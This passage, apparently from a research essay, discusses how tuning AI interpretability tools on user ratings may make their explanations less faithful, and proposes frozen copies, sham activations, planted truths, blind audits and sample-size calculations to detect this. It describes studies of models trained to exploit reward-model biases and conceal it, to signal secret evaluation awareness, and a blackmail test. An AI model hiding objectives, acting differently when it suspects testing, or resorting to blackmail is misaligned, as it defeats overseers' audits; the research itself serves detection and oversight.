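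The evidence therefore supports the milder form of drift better than the severe one. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. This is the most likely outcome for claims that users cannot check. Faithfulness could also fall, as it did in some of Ferreira and colleagues' tests, though those results depended on the task and the reward model.

The amount of feedback also differs. Wen and colleagues had 38,716 comparisons from the public's choices between chatbot replies, far more than a few dozen auditors would produce in a few months. Light tuning on a small number of ratings might change a tool very little. But developers who want to make a verbaliser's prose more readable could use a ready-made reward model, like the ones in Ferreira and colleagues' study, instead of waiting for auditors' ratings. The tool would then learn from the preferences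 of people who had never seen an activation description.

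## Controls and tests that would prevent or expose drift

Developers can let user feedback change only the presentation of an explanation, as Vineis and colleagues did with their diabetes system. This can make explanations more readable without letting users' expectations change the findings. It is harder to do with an activation verbaliser, which produces the finding and the prose in one step. Developers would have to leave the verbaliser alone, tune a second model to rewrite its descriptions, and check each rewrite for claims it had added, dropped or made to sound more certain. Under this restriction, feedback cannot improve the content, even when a user spots a real error. Changing only the presentation can also do harm, as in Silva and colleagues' study, where drivers accepted more wrong advice when their ratings controlled only the format.

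An anchor lets feedback change the content but limits how much. It protects only the claims that affect its score, and developers can test which claims do. Denamganaï cites an audit that adds a sentence to a description and tests whether the reconstructor uses it. If adding a false sentence about the model's motive left the reconstruction unchanged, the anchor would not be protecting claims about motives, and approval could change them without limit.

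Anchors also have side effects. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 500 steps. After the first 100, the descriptions became less useful for identifying the method the model had used on a maths problem or when a book was written, although reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training may replace information an auditor could use with information that is more useful for reconstructing the activation.

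The researchers also tried a second anchor, a language model that rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, probably because vague claims are rarely false. When they used it only for 50 extra steps at the end, checkable claims became much more accurate. The only clear loss was that the tool became less likely to report concepts the researchers had injected into the model. Developers therefore need to keep testing an anchored tool as it trains and be ready to stop early.

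The least demanding control is a frozen copy of the tool from before tuning. It does not prevent drift, but without it nobody can later establish what tuning changed. Storing the copy takes few resources, though running every check twice takes more. The copy may also go out of date when the target model changes. However, the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained on original models worked on fine-tuned versions without retraining, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. After a large update, the frozen copy might still do worse than the tuned tool simply because it is older.

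### Stopping after calibration

Developers could also freeze a tool after a limited period of tuning, as Carmena suggested for decoders. This would limit how much users' ratings can influence it. *Post-Adaptation Effects in a Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface Online Coadaptive Paradigm* (Cunha, Perdikis and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens to BCI users when the decoder stops adapting. Twenty beginners played a version of Whack-A-Mole in which they imagined squeezing a lemon to hit a ghost and relaxed when the ghost was gone. The software fitted a decoder to the first ten trials and refitted it every ten trials for three runs, or about 30 minutes. Everyone then played two more runs with the last decoder.

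Accuracy averaged about 61% in both phases, with no significant difference (*p* = 0.455). Participants felt about equally in control, and most measures of how well their brain patterns could be told apart did not change significantly. In a simulation, the decoder from the first ten trials did significantly worse than later decoders, so adaptation had helped. Cunha and colleagues think one run of adaptation was enough.

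The experiment had no group whose decoder kept adapting, and the fixed decoder always came last, so practice could have hidden a loss of accuracy. Accuracy also had little room to fall. A participant needed about 58% to do clearly better than guessing, and five to seven of the 20 fell short, depending on how the researchers counted. The session took place on one day, but brain signals tend to shift most between days.

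That last limitation matters less for interpretability tools, whose target models are usually stable. The main drawback of stopping adaptation is that the tool can't learn from errors users find later, though developers can save those for the next version. As the loan example showed, stopping when approval has risen can leave an anchored tool near its lowest accuracy, so the decision to stop should depend on a test of accuracy.

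### Keeping the test out of the training

A test of accuracy is less informative once developers have tuned the tool to pass it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the size of this effect in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using the reasoning that three small language models wrote when answering multiple-choice questions. Researchers have several ways to score the faithfulness of such reasoning. They can cut it short, insert a mistake or replace it with dots, which should make a model that relied on the reasoning less confident in its answer. They can paraphrase it, which should change nothing. Or they can make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step and see whether the answer changes.

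Sun and colleagues tuned the models on one measure at a time and checked the others. Among the four measures that alter the text of the reasoning, tuning on one raised another in 45 of 72 cases on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on the other. We would expect about 36 on each set if the measures were unrelated. Tuning on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Tuning on unlearning raised the text-based measures more consistently, in 47 of 55 cases. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes this study, concludes that researchers should use these measures together and not treat them as interchangeable.

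The study gives developers a reason not to present a rising reconstruction score as proof that a tool trained for reconstruction has stayed faithful, although it did not involve activation verbalisers and cannot show which measure is right. Developers need at least one measure that played no part in tuning. They also shouldn't use that measure to choose between versions, since repeatedly keeping the version with the best score gradually fits the tool to the test. Each set of test questions therefore becomes less useful as it is reused, and developers have to keep producing good new ones.

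Reporting several scores separately also helps. Lek and colleagues do this for information, support from the text and writing quality. In a single overall score, better writing could cancel out a loss of support.

### Sham activations

Most people who used the disconnected virtual hand believed they controlled it, but the researchers knew they didn't. Interpretability researchers can set up the same situation by running the tool on the correct activation in some cases and on one from a different text in others, then showing users the results without saying which is which. If users rate both equally highly, their ratings do not depend on what the tool read from the model.

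In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran a related check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, erasing what it had learned, and some methods still produced nearly the same map. Those maps had looked convincing largely because they traced the outlines of objects in the image.

A verbaliser might produce obvious nonsense when given random numbers, and an activation from an unrelated text would usually be easy to recognise from the topic the verbaliser describes. To test claims about motives, researchers could give the same text to two versions of the target model, one with a planted motive and one without, and swap their activations. The verbaliser's reports should then differ only in the motive they describe.

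Automatic scores need a sham condition too. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares reconstructions with mismatched activations to find the score expected by chance. If reconstructions had a similarity of 0.85 to the right activations and 0.75 to the wrong ones, most of the 0.85 would reflect what all the activations have in common.

A tool can pass these checks and still add nothing to what a reader could learn from the target model's text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) therefore recommends tests that a good oracle should be able to pass but that are hard for a model given only the text. The researchers also trained a model on the text instead of the activations. It did about as well as the oracle, but they consider this result too uncertain to be strong evidence.

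Bazzani and Mossing built tests of the recommended kind from facts that Qwen3-8B seems to register but does not report well, such as a writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a test like this has to suit the model under study and may stop working when a stronger model replaces it.

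### Planted truths and blind audits

Researchers can use planted truths to compare the frozen and tuned versions of a tool in a blind audit. People or AI agents who don't know those truths investigate the target model with the frozen version, the tuned version or neither.

Secret words are the simplest case because every answer is either right or wrong. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used 20 of them to study whether the confidence of four oracles predicts their accuracy, with 6,000 samples for each method. A calibrated oracle would be right on 80% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence. Without activations, an oracle would receive the same input whatever the secret word was, so it could be right at most once in 20.

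Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring confidence. In one, they asked the oracle to state a number from 0 to 100. In another, they asked the same question 20 times and counted how often the most common answer came up. In a third, they gave up on free writing and scored each of the 20 possible words directly. The last three columns below show how often a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 50% would be useless:

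| Oracle for | Correct, writing freely | Correct, choosing from the list | Stated number | Agreement over 20 answers | Choosing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% | 96% |

An oracle's stated confidence did not show whether its answer was right. In one example, an oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while the agreement scores were 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. This matters for tuning because users see the stated confidence and may well reward it. Agreement is harder to inflate through the wording of a single answer. But if tuning taught a tool to give the same pleasing falsehood every time, agreement would still be high, so developers should check calibration again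 after tuning. Five secret words with known answers were enough to adjust the agreement method.

The list also revealed information that the oracles left out of their free answers. When a free answer was wrong, the oracle still scored the right word highest in a third to a half of cases. Developers could use this to diagnose a tuned tool. If its free answers got worse but its choices from a list did not, tuning would have changed what the tool writes rather than what it can read. An auditor looking for an unknown motive could not use this check, because they would have no list to give the tool.

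Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planted an objective closer to what auditors worry about. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the reward models used in training. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. In an earlier audit of a model with this objective, three of four human teams found the objective without knowing beforehand what it was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead used an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the published audit. The agent succeeded if its report showed that the model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon.

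Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The autoencoder didn't help when agents could search just the documents that contained the invented study, because they usually found the study quickly anyway. It also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases agents found.

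The grading is a weak point because the people who built the tool decided what counted as success. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the reports using a rubric. To calibrate the rubric, two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand, adjusted it until the grader's marks agreed with theirs, and then froze it for all the runs. Freezing it was good practice, but they had also added a clause that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought an earlier rubric undervalued. That clause favoured tools like theirs. In a test for drift, people with no stake in the tool should write the rubric, and the graders should not know which version produced each report.

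The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. Its success therefore does not prove that it got the answer from the activations. The test is still realistic, because auditors would also start with a copy of the model they were investigating.

### Pushing the answer in a known direction

Sometimes researchers can't plant the answer but can make a particular answer more or less likely to be true. For example, Claude may suspect that it is being tested without saying so, and researchers can't check this directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should affect this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 and checked whether the verbaliser's descriptions shifted accordingly.

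The researchers first compared safety and capability tests with ordinary use. In 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions suggested that the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations. The researchers then shifted the model's activations toward or away from those produced by a prompt stating that the model was being tested. On all six tests they tried, the descriptions changed in the expected direction. Finally, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

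Each result has another possible explanation. A verbaliser that merely recognised test-like text would pass two of the checks, because tests are recognisable from their text and rewriting changes that text. Shifting the activations avoids that problem but adds the signal artificially, so it shows that the tool can detect the signal, not that the signal normally represents a belief. The three checks are more convincing together than any one alone, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the descriptions and the belief move in the same direction.

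The percentages themselves mean little, because the researchers counted a transcript as aware if any of 50 descriptions suggested it. Suppose each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others. The share of transcripts wrongly counted would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The method can also miss signs of awareness. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, these signs appeared less often in the descriptions than in Claude's own words, apparently because the 50 positions covered little of a long response.

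Another language model classified which descriptions suggested awareness, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. This agreement shows that the grader classifies descriptions much as the researchers do, but it cannot show that the descriptions are true. A comparison between tuned and frozen tools would be less affected by these problems, because both versions would be tested with the same grader and at the same positions in the text. If the tuned version responded less to the three changes, it would have become less sensitive.

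In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) planted an answer that varies from one prompt to the next. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to a response whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training suppressed any discussion of this in the model's reasoning. The symbol then appeared in almost every response to one standard set of exam questions and in about 15% of ordinary chats. When the prompt stated that the chats were an evaluation, the figure rose to 62%.

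Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten simple classifiers, 22 scores from a method that translates activations into likely words, and activation oracles, but none was reliable. They did not test autoencoders, so their results do not contradict those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. However, the results do suggest that a tool could follow the average in the right direction and still be unreliable for a single conversation.

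The symbol may be an imperfect label. On one set of harmful requests, it appeared in only 5% of answers, although 14% of the original model's answers had included a suspicion that it was being tested. If the trained model sometimes detects a test but omits the symbol, some correct readings would count as errors.

### Random changes and new users

Waggoner proposed making small random changes to a decoder to tell whether its user had changed. Developers of interpretability tools could use random changes to find out what their users reward, by inserting a known false statement into a small random share of explanations and comparing their ratings with those of the unaltered ones. The difference would let developers estimate *a*, the weight users give to faithfulness in the selection formula. If users approved of 80% of the unaltered explanations and 79% of the altered ones, their ratings would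 contain almost no information about that kind of error, and developers should not tune their tools on them.

The altered explanations should describe models with planted truths, so that the errors are certain and nobody acts on them in a real audit. Developers would have to keep users' ratings of these explanations out of tuning and tell the users about the test afterwards. Users who know about the test in advance will probably read more carefully than usual, which would make their ratings look more informative than they normally are.

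Developers can also give users the frozen tool in randomly chosen sessions, so that growing familiarity with the tool or an easier case that day can't systematically bias the comparison with the adaptive version.

Ratings from people who took no part in tuning provide another check. If the tuned tool gets higher ratings only from the people who tuned it, it has probably adjusted to their particular tastes, or they have become used to its phrases. If newcomers also prefer it, the change is more general but not necessarily an improvement, because new auditors with the same training may share the old auditors' mistakes. The test should therefore include questions for which the newcomers recorded a wrong expectation beforehand. Researchers should also examine the results for each group of users, since Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to behave badly with only 2% of users.

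### A study of tuned and frozen tools

One experiment can combine several of these controls. Suppose a bank's AI model approves or rejects loan applications, and developers have tuned a verbaliser on loan officers' ratings. Researchers recruit officers who gave no ratings and randomly assign them to the frozen or the tuned tool. They also randomise whether each officer's tool reads the real activations or shuffled ones, which come from a different application. The applications need to be similar enough that a description of the wrong one does not stand out.

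Each officer reads an application and an explanation, rates the explanation from 1 to 7, and predicts whether the model's decision would change if one detail, such as the postcode, were different. The researchers get the right answer by changing the detail and running the model again. They choose the cases so that the decision changes half the time, which means that guessing would give 50%. With invented numbers, the results might be:

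| | Real activations | Shuffled activations |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, frozen tool | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Average rating, tuned tool | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Correct predictions, frozen tool | 70% | 55% |
| Correct predictions, tuned tool | 70% | 55% |

Tuning raised the ratings by 0.8 whether or not the explanation described the right application, so the increase cannot have come from a better reading of the activations. Predictions did not improve, so the officers liked the tuned explanations more without learning more from them. If predictions are a fair measure of faithfulness, this is the milder form of drift. Both versions still reflect something real in the activations, since officers did 15 points better with real activations than with shuffled ones.

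The developers would have no reason to keep tuning on these ratings and could not present the higher ratings as evidence of a better tool. If they wanted the more pleasant style, they could use the frozen tool for the content and a separate model for the wording.

If prediction accuracy rose to 76% with real activations and stayed at 55% with shuffled ones, the tuned tool would be giving officers more information about each case. If accuracy rose by the same amount with both, the tool might have learned how the bank's model usually behaves, which is useful but does not require reading the activations. A fall to 65% with real activations would point to the severe form of drift.

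The researchers should run a small pilot first, because the frozen tool may not help people predict anything. Bazzani and Mossing cite research in which several tools that read activations, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. If people's predictions were equally accurate whether the frozen tool read real or shuffled activations, tuning could do little to reduce its usefulness, and the study would need to use planted truths instead of predictions.

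Researchers should also tune more than one copy of the tool. Bazzani and Mossing trained each version of their autoencoder three times from different random starting points. One of their tests looked for signs that the model knew it had made something up, and its results varied so much between runs that they did not use it to compare versions. With a single tuned copy, researchers could mistake random variation in training for an effect of the ratings. They would also need a copy trained for equally long without ratings.

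### How many judgements it takes

Small studies would often miss the severe form of drift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements needed in each arm of the study is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term measures how much individual judgements vary, and the last term is the square of the difference. Detecting a fall of ten points, to 60%, would take only about 350 judgements per arm.

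Judgements by the same officer are not independent, since some officers are better than others. If each officer makes *m* judgements and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the total number of judgements must increase by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each arm would then need almost 2,700 judgements from about 134 officers, and all four arms would need more than 530 officers. Detecting a difference of the same size between tuning's effects on real and shuffled activations would take roughly twice as many officers.

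Few developers will find that many loan officers, let alone that many auditors of AI models. They could use fewer participants by having everyone use both tools on different cases. This removes much of the variation between individuals, though learning from one tool may affect how people use the other. Developers could also test accuracy automatically, as Torrielli and colleagues did, and ask people only for ratings. Clustering is still a problem in automatic tests. The 6,000 samples for each oracle came from 20 secret words, and accuracy on some words was about ten times as high as on others.

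A study that finds no change should report how large a change it could have missed. With 200 independent judgements per arm and 70% correct in both, the true difference could be up to about 9 percentage points in either direction.

### Claims that no test covers

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic's descriptions are about 64% accurate for general topics and 24% for specific quotes or numbers. These figures, like the rest of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study of confabulation, cover only claims about the input text. Nobody can calculate the accuracy of claims that a model suspects a trap or wants to please its grader.

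Planted motives are a substitute, but researchers usually create them through a burst of training on one theme, and a motive that developed gradually might be harder to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model stores some information in a form it cannot put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to name the trigger, even though other methods could detect it. A verbaliser built from that model might miss the trigger too, and a test with secret words would not reveal this failure because secret words are easy to name.

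It is unclear what would make some claims true. In the blackmail test, one description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Researchers can check whether Claude behaves differently when the scenario looks less artificial, and whether changing the relevant activations changes its choice. Those checks can reveal the effects of an internal state, but they cannot establish that the scenario "feels" like anything to Claude, or that Claude attributes a purpose to whoever wrote it. Šekrst and Geld point to a similar problem in people, whose accounts of their own reasons can differ from what caused their behaviour. Psychologists can at least sometimes expose the difference by manipulating the real cause.

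Users have no better evidence about such claims than researchers do, so developers should leave users' ratings of these claims out of tuning altogether.
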